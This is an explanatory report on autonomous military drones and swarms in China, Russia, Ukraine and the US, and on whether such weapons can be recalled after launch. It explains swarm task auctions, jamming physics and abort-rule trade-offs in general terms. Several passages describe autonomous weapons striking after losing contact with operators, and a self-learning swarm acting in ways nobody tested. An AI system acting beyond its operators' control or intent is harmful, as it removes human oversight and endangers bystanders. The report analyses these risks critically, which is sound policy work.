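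The figure of 200 is a poor measure of military ability. In 2015 one pilot at the Naval Postgraduate School in California controlled 50 drones, and a Chinese state company beat that record a year later. Those drones could do little more than fly together at a set distance. Light shows have since flown hundreds of drones, but each follows a preprogrammed path. A swarm's usefulness in war depends on how much the drones can work out for themselves after the plan goes wrong, and a film of them flying together doesn't show this.

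On 25 March 2026 CCTV showed Atlas, a complete system made up of a Swarm-2 ground combat vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it the first demonstration of the full process and quoted a Chinese military commentator who saw evidence of autonomous coordination and precise attacks. The broadcast shows that China has a working launcher and drones for it. It is much weaker evidence of autonomy because people could have assigned the targets and roles before take-off, as they could have with the Geran swarms that Russia claims.

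Small drones that fly for about an hour can't go far, so China is also working on larger vehicles to carry them. The Jiutian, a big unmanned aircraft meant to release swarms of smaller drones in the air, made its first flight in December 2025, according to state media. A first flight is an early test of the aircraft, and the Jiutian would still have to release a working swarm. At sea, the assault ship Sichuan, which began trials in November 2025, has an electromagnetic catapult that can launch several types of aircraft, including drones.

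The PLA presented armed robot dogs, which it calls "wolves", at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Their manufacturer, the state-owned China South Industries Group, wants to link packs of them with swarms of aerial drones. FDD's *China's War Wolves* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, argues that an army that loses machines instead of soldiers could keep attacking under fire when a human unit would stop. That seems plausible, but it is an inference about tactics. The parade did not show whether the robots choose their own targets or a soldier chooses them by remote control. The robot dogs in the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe were for observation and surveillance.

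### How a swarm divides its tasks when links fail

One person can't fly 200 drones separately, so the operator of a swarm gives general orders, such as to search an area, and the drones work out the details. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology, said on CCTV that each drone has an algorithm with which it "negotiates" with the others. Together they choose routes, keep their distance and redistribute roles. CCTV claimed that the drones kept working under jamming, even after losing direct contact with the operator.

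Robotics researchers often handle this kind of negotiation as an auction, and the Chinese algorithm may well be a variant. Suppose three drones have two vehicles to inspect. Each drone calculates how long it would take to reach each vehicle and sends the figures to its neighbours:

| Drone | Time to vehicle 1 | Time to vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| B | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
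| C | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

All three drones now have the same figures and apply the same rule, to minimize total flying time. They therefore all assign A to vehicle 1 and C to vehicle 2, and keep B in reserve, without needing a leader. If the enemy shoots A down, the others stop receiving its messages. After a few seconds they treat its task as open and compare figures again, and B flies to vehicle 1. The operator doesn't have to do anything or even know that A is gone.

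Jamming the operator's link would not interrupt any of this, and the links between the drones are harder to jam because they are short. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a drone 200 metres away comes through 10,000 times more strongly than an equally powerful transmitter 20 kilometres away. A jammer at that distance would have to be far more powerful than the drone's transmitter, or move much closer, to drown out its signal.

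Jamming can still disrupt a swarm, however. Bradley told The Wall Street Journal that drones cannot yet see well enough to locate one another. Current swarms therefore depend almost entirely on radio contact between drones, which electronic warfare easily disrupts. If a jammer cuts those links, the swarm breaks into smaller groups or single drones, each working from a different picture of which drone is doing what. Two drones may then attack the same vehicle and leave another alone. Better cameras and recognition software could help, and Russia's V2U drones may already use wing markings to recognise one another. CCTV's claim about jamming is hard to assess without knowing how strong the jammer was and which links it attacked.

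The same independence makes the swarm harder for its own side to stop, unless the designers add an abort rule that needs no link.

### What CETC says is missing

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, published an unusually frank assessment of Chinese swarms in September 2026. One of its research institutes wrote that many people are too easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together. It proposed judging swarms by five abilities, and for each of them it listed progress and a remaining weakness. Global Times summarised the article:

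| Ability | What CETC claims | What CETC says still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Keeping mixed swarms of different vehicles going where the enemy blocks their signals |
| Sensing | Drones combine their data to select, identify and locate targets, including camouflaged ones | Recognising small targets in cluttered surroundings |
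| Planning | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and share out tasks | Inventing tactics and adapting them against an opponent |
| Carrying out missions | Swarms cover the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination among air, ground and sea vehicles and among the armed services |
| Learning | Swarms improve through trial and error and practice against opponents | Learning entirely on their own during operations |

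The claims in the middle column come from a company with an interest in the technology, and outsiders have not confirmed them. The admissions deserve more trust because they make a Chinese product look worse, although a research institute may also list gaps in the hope of getting money to fill them. The admissions also qualify what CCTV has shown: CETC wants priority for research on resistance to jamming, which suggests that the televised trial did not settle the matter. Small targets in cluttered surroundings are also what a swarm would face in a town or a wood.

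The last row also matters for control, because a swarm that changes its behaviour during operations may act in ways that nobody saw in testing. CETC sees this kind of self-directed learning as the next frontier, but China's diplomats list it among the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon.

CETC also complained that companies in its industry duplicate one another's projects, use incompatible standards and pay too much attention to hype. It called for more realistic exercises.

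### Why the PLA wants autonomy

One motive is that the PLA's soldiers and commanders have not fought for almost half a century. The CSET researchers write in *China's AI Arsenal* that political and military leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command to keep up in a fast-moving war. AI that anticipates an enemy's movements could partly make up for these weaknesses. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, sees a growing consensus in Chinese military writing that autonomous systems could outperform people in specific tactical missions.

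But the lack of experience also makes such systems harder to build. Military AI needs data that isn't on the internet, such as classified images of weapons and the signals of enemy radars, and an army that has rarely fought has collected less of it. China is trying to learn from other countries' wars. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls its effort to study Ukraine the most systematic of any outside power, but says there are limits to what an army can learn from a war it is not fighting. Russia's engineers concluded at the front that jamming makes drones that act on their own more valuable, and Cheung and other analysts say China has learned this too.

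PLA writers were interested in drone swarms before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that they have discussed how one command post might coordinate dozens of drones since at least 2020. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* notes that researchers with links to the PLA have also studied lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, especially in a war over Taiwan. In October 2024 a group of Chinese military theorists compared AI to gunpowder. China invented gunpowder, but many Chinese think others turned it into better weapons.

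China's factories can also make a million or more cheap and capable drones a year. The Wall Street Journal put American output in the tens of thousands, at prices many times higher. Autonomy would let the PLA use this industrial advantage without training a pilot for each drone.

### Civilian companies in the supply chain

Much of that industry is civilian. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government encourages commercial companies and universities to work for the armed forces, partly because the big state defence companies have struggled with AI. Hundreds of civilian suppliers outside the traditional defence network play a growing part in the PLA's AI purchases, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* (2025). The detailed public requests that CSET collected were probably meant to attract such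 companies, and subsidies and tax incentives make the work more attractive. But many requests exclude companies less than three years old. Chinese suppliers also depend partly on foreign technology, since the PLA has asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

ISW reports that commercial drone makers have also invested heavily in swarms. In July 2026, Chinese meteorologists used a civilian swarm to observe a typhoon throughout its landfall. Coordination software that keeps drones apart in a storm could plausibly help them in an attack, though recognizing targets is a separate problem.

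FPRI's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), by Seth Hosford, examines this connection in drone components. Hosford thinks China is far ahead of other countries in producing batteries, and he points to research on lithium-sulphur cells that could store much more energy for their weight, letting a drone fly farther or carry a heavier load. He also mentions work on data links, stealth coatings and protection against false navigation signals. His argument is about where military technology may come from in future. Better batteries would be worth developing for cars alone, so the research itself is not evidence of a weapons programme.

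Because of the overlap, China could withdraw a military swarm from service and still have the factories, the engineers and most of the software. It could rebuild the swarm fairly quickly, and a foreign government would find it hard to tell whether it was doing so.

### Falling behind and losing control

Chinese officers and researchers have published doubts about military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. These writers saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many worried that the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding it, a concern that tends to lead writers to argue for moving faster.

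The risk of losing control gives China a reason to slow down. According to the Wall Street Journal, the PLA's swarms might fail in a real war, or they might work so well that they make deadly decisions which commanders neither understand nor control. That loss of control should trouble the Communist Party in particular. At the July 2026 Politburo session, Xi said that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command" (Reuters, *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports*, 2026). He was talking about corruption and the loyalty of soldiers, but a swarm that has lost contact with its operator can't receive a new command from the party either.

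Machines are attractive to a party that worries about its officers, because they won't take bribes or plot against the leadership. But the CSET researchers warn that the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems in place of weak officers, and that relying on them too much could lead it to misread an opponent's signals. Officers are also unlikely to overrule a computer that their leaders bought because they don't trust the officers' judgement.

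The party therefore has its own reason to want weapons it can recall, whatever its rivals do, but there is little public evidence that it has asked for them. Probasco and colleagues describe no request for a way to recall a swarm, although they excluded most requests for autonomous vehicles from their study.

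## What are the United States, Ukraine and others doing?

There is only some truth in the claim, often made as part of the reply about rivals, that democracies would restrain their military AI while Russia and China would not. The American and Ukrainian governments have public rules about people's role in an attack, and journalists and legislators can embarrass them for breaking those rules. But the Pentagon has asked for about $54 billion for drones and other unmanned systems, and Ukraine says it has tested drones that pick their own targets.

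### What Replicator promised and delivered

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Pentagon used the word "autonomous" broadly. One of the first purchases, the Switchblade 600, normally attacks a target its operator has picked.

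The deadline passed in August 2025, and press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. Robertson (2025) had already described the programme's prospects as doubtful that January, in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* blames the delays on unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks. Neither account suggests that the Pentagon held back out of caution.

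Sources also disagree about the goal. The Cipher Brief puts it at hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones by 2028, while Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* puts it at thousands. The smaller figure matches what Hicks announced. The larger one is probably the goal of Drone Dominance, a later Pentagon program to buy cheap attack drones in bulk.

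### A budget request 240 times larger

The Pentagon has since folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, which oversees the development of unmanned systems. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. That is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief, which also reports that officials want to turn the group into a full military command.

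Both comparisons make the increase look bigger than it is. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the money covers "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training, so some of the growth probably comes from putting existing kinds of spending under one heading. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the money. Spread over all five, it comes to roughly $11 billion a year, about a fifth of the Marine Corps figure but still more than twenty times the $500 million the Pentagon requested for Replicator in 2025. It is unclear how much would pay for autonomous weapons, since an unmanned system can have a remote pilot instead.

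Congress may not provide all of it. The Cipher Brief says the request is part of a reconciliation package, a special budget bill separate from the annual defence spending bill. McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, reported in August that three of the four House and Senate committees had marked up the Pentagon's spending plans. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion above the discretionary request for priorities that include drones and defences against them. But the committee wants steady annual increases and warns that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve its aims. Roger Wicker and Mike Rogers, the Republican leaders of the two armed services committees, have cautioned against such a large reorganisation without a clear strategy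 for ethical and operational oversight. Russia and China lack this form of restraint, though the argument so far is mostly about how to spend the money.

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He set up seven "pace-setting projects". One, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another develops AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. That plan can conflict with suppliers' own limits on how their models are used, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic showed.

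In current American practice, AI may detect, identify and rank targets while a person decides whether to attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). But the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban autonomous weapons, so the United States could field more of them without breaking its own policy.

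### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 the magazine New Scientist published a claim that Ukraine had already gone further. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in about mid-2024 a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in what they called "Terminator mode". He said the drones cut their communications link, searched the area with onboard AI and attacked what they found.

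Nobody could watch or intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Pilots later inspected the area with other drones and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit.

If that is accurate, these were autonomous weapons by any of the usual definitions, and they had a much wider choice of targets than the Russian drone that flew to one petrol station. Only the area and the battery seem to have limited what they could attack. Some accounts call the ten drones a swarm, but none describes them sharing information or dividing up tasks.

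Almost all the evidence comes from Kokhanovskyy's own statements. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, calls his statements the only evidence of such deaths. He works in the industry that would sell these drones, which gives him a reason to exaggerate what they can do. But he was also admitting to something that conflicts with his government's official position.

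The inspection flights don't prove much either. A pilot arriving later could see a damaged truck and casualties but not necessarily tell which weapon had hit them, and artillery and piloted drones attacked that stretch of front constantly. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, but a manufacturer can't independently confirm his own claim. The usual checks would be operator logs or video, and a drone without a link to an operator may leave neither.

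Even taken at face value, the result was modest, with ten drones hitting at most three targets. If each hit took one drone, the success rate was at most 30 per cent, compared with the 70 to 80 per cent that Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers estimate for drones with terminal guidance. The comparison is rough because some of the ten may have found nothing to attack. But the low rate suggests one reason why *Line Crossed?* could still describe the test as a one-off two years later.

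### What Ukraine normally does

Ukraine's AI drones ordinarily use terminal guidance, in which the software takes over only for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* summarises a study of the technology by Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who also studied Russia's drones. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024. Bondar could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000 of them, or about 0.5 per cent, though she thought the true number might be much higher.

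Ukrainian developers didn't start from scratch. As Bondar describes it, they made the guidance software in roughly these steps:

1. They took free, publicly available recognition models.
2. Volunteers and officials labelled battlefield images in a standard format. The government stored these in Delta, its military intelligence system.
3. Companies put together datasets for a particular type of drone, and often for one sector of the front, because a tank looks different from high above than from a small drone near the ground.
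4. They trained the models on government computers, so that the classified images never left.
5. They installed only the finished model on the drone, in encrypted form, so that Russia could not easily copy it from a wreck.

Russia seems to have skipped the encryption with the Molniya.

Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense estimated that this would "easily" raise their killing power twelve-fold, which looks far too high. If half of the drones hit four times as often and the rest stay the same, total hits rise by a factor of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. That increase would still be very valuable to an army, and it would not require any drone to choose its own target.

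Use has grown since. Censor.NET, a Ukrainian news site, reports in *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* that the number of hits with AI guidance rose tenfold during the year. Brave1 is the government's programme for defence start-ups. In its trial, drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle, lock onto it from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six companies passed, and the defence ministry recommended their products for purchase. The test was lenient, because a drone with a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt would have a 50% chance of passing.

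The ministry described this as a strike in "fully autonomous mode" and, in the same announcement, said that a human decides. Both can be true if the pilot approves the target before handing over control. The module already detects vehicles, locks on and steers. It is not an autonomous weapon mainly because it has to wait for a person's approval, and a software update could remove that requirement without visibly changing the drone.

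Ukraine's air defences are also close to full autonomy. In one interceptor system, software handles 95 per cent of the process of shooting down a Shahed drone, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*. The operator watches the approaching drones, selects one and gives the command. Mistakes are less dangerous here because the target is a machine, although debris can still fall on people.

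Ukrainian soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* likewise say that people still decide whether to attack. That is probably true of the great majority of strikes.

### The former minister's tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026, told the New York Times about an exception late that month. He said Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous AI system in Russian-occupied Crimea. He also said the drones went after fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. Two Romanian accounts of the interview differ slightly. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”* reports that the drones targeted the depots, while Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul”* reports that they hit them.

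Fedorov's statement is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's that Ukraine has such weapons, because Fedorov ran the ministry and was talking about recent events. It is much weaker evidence that nobody got hurt, because Ukraine can't send investigators to occupied Crimea and drones without a link send back no video. Meduza says only that no one has reported any deaths from the attacks.

The tests appear to conflict with Ukraine's rules, but sources describe those rules differently. UNITED24 Media writes that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which would allow attacks on fuel tanks. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits all AI in the final stage, which can't be right, because Ukraine uses AI most in that stage.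 If the narrower version is correct, the tests may have been within the rules. Otherwise, Fedorov's ministry broke or waived them. According to Tom's Hardware, officials were also discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

The Crimean tests technically resemble the Russian ones in Zaporizhzhia. The clearest difference is in the targets each side chose. Russia sent its drones to petrol stations in a city and to military recruitment centres, while Ukraine, according to Fedorov, attacked only fuel depots and military equipment.

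### Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known earlier case comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo. The report covers fighting in 2020 between Libya's internationally recognised government and the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by either larger armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as" the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator.

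The panel's report does not establish that an autonomous drone killed anyone, although news stories based on it reported the first such killing. The panel did not identify a particular attack by a Kargu-2 or link any death to one. It described how the drones were programmed, which doesn't show that anyone used them that way on the day, and STM says that an operator has to approve an attack. Somebody may well have died in a Kargu-2 attack, since the drones carry explosives and the troops were under fire.

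### Which case was first?

At least four cases now compete for the title, and the evidence for them differs in kind:

| Case | Evidence that software chose the target | Evidence of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN experts' description of how the drones were programmed | None tied to a Kargu-2 |
| Ten quadcopters, Chasiv Yar, 2024 | One manufacturer's account | Soldiers and a truck seen afterwards, according to the same man |
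| Russian V2U, Ukraine, 2025 | Recovered drones with recognition software and, from October, no link | Bondar mentions civilian casualties without naming any |
| Russian Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Parts from similar drones, and code that only Ukrainians have read | Three named civilians |

Some of the rival claims are compatible. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) concerns civilians killed by a Russian weapon, so an earlier Ukrainian attack on soldiers would not contradict it. Others are overstated. Small Wars Journal writes that the Chasiv Yar test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat, but the UN panel had reported such a use five years earlier.

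OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, goes furthest and calls the test the first confirmed case of AI systems causing deaths in combat, although nobody had confirmed it. For the test to be the first, the definition would also have to exclude any earlier deaths from AI-guided drones or from strikes on targets proposed by software such as Israel's Lavender. Mines have been killing people for well over a century without anyone selecting the victims, so "first" can only mean first with software that recognises objects.

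The Zaporizhzhia case has the strongest evidence, because there are named victims and wreckage from closely similar drones, but it is unlikely to have been the first. Tom's Hardware suspects that other countries crossed the line before Ukraine did. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because an attack is easy to hide when the drone keeps no record and sends no video. A government that wants to argue that the line has already been crossed can cite whichever case suits it.

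### How each state uses the others

Hicks announced Replicator as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Senate Appropriations Committee cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify its 2027 recommendations. Many of the Chinese officers and engineers whose articles CSET studied worried that the PLA was behind the United States in military AI. Russia is responding more to Ukrainian jamming than to other countries' autonomous weapons, but Ukraine now cites the resulting Russian drones as a reason to develop its own.

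Fedorov makes the argument most openly. In an interview with the Washington Post, published in Spanish as Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, he said his greatest worry was that Russia and its allies would be quicker to build fully autonomous drones without communications links. He therefore wants Ukraine to build them first and dictate the rules afterwards. He also said that once the first robots are in use, the change will be practically irreversible, which seems a better reason to agree on rules beforehand than to wait.

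He told the news agency AFP much the same about Europe in The Straits Times' *Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI* (2026), saying that democracies must invest because Russia, China, Iran and North Korea are spending heavily on defence and robotics. By then he was setting up a defence company whose investors included Alex Karp, the head of the American data company Palantir. His "Army of Robots" initiative aims to have a humanoid robot kill an enemy soldier within six months, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*. He has a commercial interest in the warning, but the Molniya wreckage shows that Russia is building drones without links. Ukraine was testing its own such drones in Crimea in the same months, and a Russian official could cite those tests to argue that Russia must invest.

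Autonomous weapons also have uses that rivalry between states doesn't explain. US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, has announced its own autonomous warfare command. Its spokesperson told Task & Purpose that DAWG's resources would help it with, among other things, "countering narcoterrorism".

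## Can a weapon be stopped after launch?

Crews cannot recall most ordinary ammunition once they have fired it. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away spends roughly a minute in the air, and if a bus drives into the target area during that minute, the gun crew cannot stop the shell. Armies accept this because the shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it. The crew of a drone without a data link, such as those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia, cannot recall it either, but they have more reason to want to, because its software is still choosing what to hit.

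Designers have six main ways to stop an attack after launch. They can let a person send an abort command over a data link. They can also build in a time limit, a geographic limit, a self-destruct mechanism, a self-deactivation mechanism, or a rule that the weapon holds fire when it loses contact.

### Calling off an attack by radio

To abort an attack, the operator presses a button and the ground station transmits a short coded message. The drone's receiver checks the code, and the autopilot breaks off the dive and then climbs away, flies home or crashes somewhere empty. AeroVironment calls this feature "wave-off" on its Switchblade munitions. A slow drone could still miss a vehicle if the command arrived two or three seconds before impact. At 60 kilometres per hour (16.7 metres per second), banking at 45 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of 16.7² ÷ 9.8, or about 28 metres.

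Getting the abort command to the weapon is the harder part, because jamming, a hill or distance can block it. The operator also has to know that something is wrong, which usually means watching video from the drone. If the video cuts out, the operator may not know whether to abort, even if the abort button still works.

### Limits on time and area

A time limit needs only a clock and a little power, and an enemy can't jam a clock inside a drone. But it only loosely restricts where the drone can strike. At 60 kilometres per hour, a drone can fly 10 kilometres in any direction in ten minutes, so it could strike anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the limit to 20 minutes quadruples that area.

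To set a geographic limit, the crew loads the boundary's coordinates, and the autopilot turns the drone back or disarms the warhead if the drone crosses the boundary. This fails when the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong. Jamming blocks satellite navigation, and a drone flying without it can drift. If a wind of 3 metres per second pushes the drone sideways and its sensors can't measure this, it will be 360 metres off course after two minutes, which could easily put it over the wrong village. False satellite signals, which Ukraine has used to send Shahed-type drones off course, can also shift the position estimate without any warning.

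Matching the ground against stored pictures could keep a drone inside its boundary despite jamming. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a Ukrainian adviser's warning that Gerans now navigate this way. Russia presumably wants them to reach their targets despite jamming, but the same resistance to jamming could make a weapon easier to control by keeping it within its boundary.

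### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

When a limit runs out, the weapon still has to become harmless. It can self-destruct, but this needs a fuze that still works after a rough flight, and fragments fall on whoever is below. A fault could also set it off too early, over the troops who launched it. Another option is to crash at a preset point, as the Anglo-French cruise missile Storm Shadow can do if it fails to recognise its target.

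A self-deactivating weapon stops working when it loses something it needs, usually battery power. This is more dependable, because a battery runs down even if everything else has broken, but it is slow. Russia's V2U can fly for up to an hour, according to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*. When the battery dies, the drone falls with its explosive still on board, and depending on the fuze, the explosive may go off if someone handles it.

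A drone on the ground can last much longer. Both armies in Ukraine land small drones beside roads, turn off the motors and wait for vehicles to pass, using them more like mines than missiles.

### Holding fire when contact is lost

Under this rule, the ground station sends a signal every second or so, and the drone may attack only while it keeps receiving it. The designers have to decide how long the drone should wait without a signal before it aborts. At 60 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 83 metres in a 5-second wait and 500 metres in a 30-second wait. A longer wait wastes fewer drones that lost the signal only because they passed behind trees, but it lets through more attacks that nobody can call off.

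The rule also lets the enemy stop the weapon, since a jammer next to a headquarters would turn away every drone that came near. Armies bought terminal guidance to prevent this, so that a drone could finish its attack after jamming had cut the link. One compromise is to let the drone finish attacking a target that a person has already marked, but never choose a new one. That protects people elsewhere, but not somebody who walks up to a marked vehicle.

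### Two minutes beyond recall

Take a drone with the V2U's speed, which Trench Art gives as 60 kilometres per hour, but with a radio link. Its crew sends it against a military truck, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 2 kilometres away. At a kilometre a minute, it will arrive in 120 seconds. Thirty seconds after the link fails, a bus full of civilians stops beside the truck. The crew sees this through a second drone and wants to abort. The outcome depends on the rules on board:

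| Rule on board | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | The drone hits the truck after 120 seconds |
| Five-minute time limit | The same, because the attack ends well within the limit |
| Geographic limit around the truck | The same, because the truck is inside it |
| Self-deactivation when the battery is empty | The same, unless the battery happens to run out first |
| Hold fire after 10 seconds without contact | The drone turns away about 1.8 kilometres from the truck |
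| Self-destruction after 10 seconds without contact | The drone explodes at the same point, over whatever is below |

Only the rules that react to the lost link save the passengers, and an enemy can trigger those rules with a jammer. The limits on time and area restrict how far the drone can go if it misses the truck and is allowed to look for another target. With 40 minutes of battery left, it could fly another 40 kilometres. If the five-minute limit started when contact was lost, the drone could fly at most 5 kilometres from that point.

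A faster drone would spend less time beyond recall. At 180 kilometres per hour, it would cover the 2 kilometres in 40 seconds. But an operator with a working link would also have only 40 seconds to notice the bus.

### Why armies remove the link

Jamming that stops a pilot from steering a drone also blocks the abort command. An army can respond by strengthening the control link or by using drones that operate without one.

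As long as a drone's link to its operator stays open, the enemy can try to jam it or hijack it by forging commands. The enemy can also locate the operator by measuring the direction of the transmission from two receivers and finding where the lines cross, then shell that position with artillery. A drone without a link avoids these problems. Trench Art calls the V2U essentially impossible to jam and concludes that defenders can only shoot it down or hide from it. The crew that launched it has the same two options if it decides to call off the attack. Such a drone would seem to meet the criterion of "impossibility for termination", part of China's description of an unacceptable autonomous weapon.

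The conflict leaves some room for compromise, because calling off an attack takes far less communication than flying a drone. Suppose steering takes 100 short messages a second and an abort takes one. If the transmitter stretches that one message over a full second at the same power, each bit carries 100 times as much energy. A jammer would then need about 100 times as much power to block it, or to be ten times closer.

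A drone would need only a receiver to get an abort command, so it would emit no radio signal for an enemy to trace, and the ground station could stay silent unless someone wanted to abort. Giving each drone a different secret key would make the command hard to forge. An enemy who obtained one key could call off that drone's attack but could not redirect the drone at someone else.

An abort-only receiver would help most when the crew can watch the target some other way, as in the example with the bus. It would help much less when the target is far behind the front, where nobody is watching. A powerful jammer close to the target could still defeat it. It also can't enforce a hold-fire rule unless the ground station breaks its silence and transmits constantly.

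Militaries distrust anything that could switch off their weapons. The United States fits ballistic missiles with a radio-controlled destruct system for test flights but leaves it off its deployed nuclear missiles, partly for fear that an enemy might learn to trigger it. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, reflects a similar worry. It calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Such clauses would exclude an abort button that the manufacturer controls but could still allow one that the military controls.

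### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon issued the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter signed it as deputy secretary of defense. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose office rewrote the directive in 2023 complains that people keep misreading it. The directive doesn't, for example, require a human in the loop or regulate research and prototypes.

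The directive requires a weapon to break off its attack or consult an operator only if it can't finish the attack within the intended time and area. A drone cut off by jamming can't consult anyone, so in that case it would have to break off. But the drone in the example above arrives on time and in the right place, so it complies with this rule even though the bus is there.

The area limit is fairly new. In 2012 the Department of Defense required only that attacks end within the intended time. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the 2023 version of the policy added geography and left room for other limits. This was a substantial improvement, since a drone can cover a lot of ground in ten minutes. Scharre also found that tests and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave as required, now only have to "provide sufficient confidence"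 that they will. The new wording may just be more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat.

The 2012 directive also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not choose new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 text omits this requirement. Most of its effect remains, because a drone intended to choose new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and normally need approval from senior officials. But the old wording also required designers to guard against a drone doing this by accident.

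At the review before formal development, the senior officials check the planned limits on time and area, the risk to bystanders, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal opinion. Before the weapon can pass the second review and be fielded, tests must have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. So a software update that removed an American drone's need for a person's approval of each attack would normally have to go through both reviews. War on the Rocks describes the process as a simple checklist based on existing rules.

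The checklist doesn't require that anyone be able to recall the weapon in flight. Only "operator-supervised" weapons must by definition let people step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Pentagon's ethical principles do require the ability to deactivate AI that misbehaves, but the military might satisfy that by grounding the remaining drones after one bad attack. The Pentagon also doesn't want weapons to hold fire whenever something goes wrong. It counts jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure, but adds that minimising failures does not mean getting risk as low as possible by never attacking.

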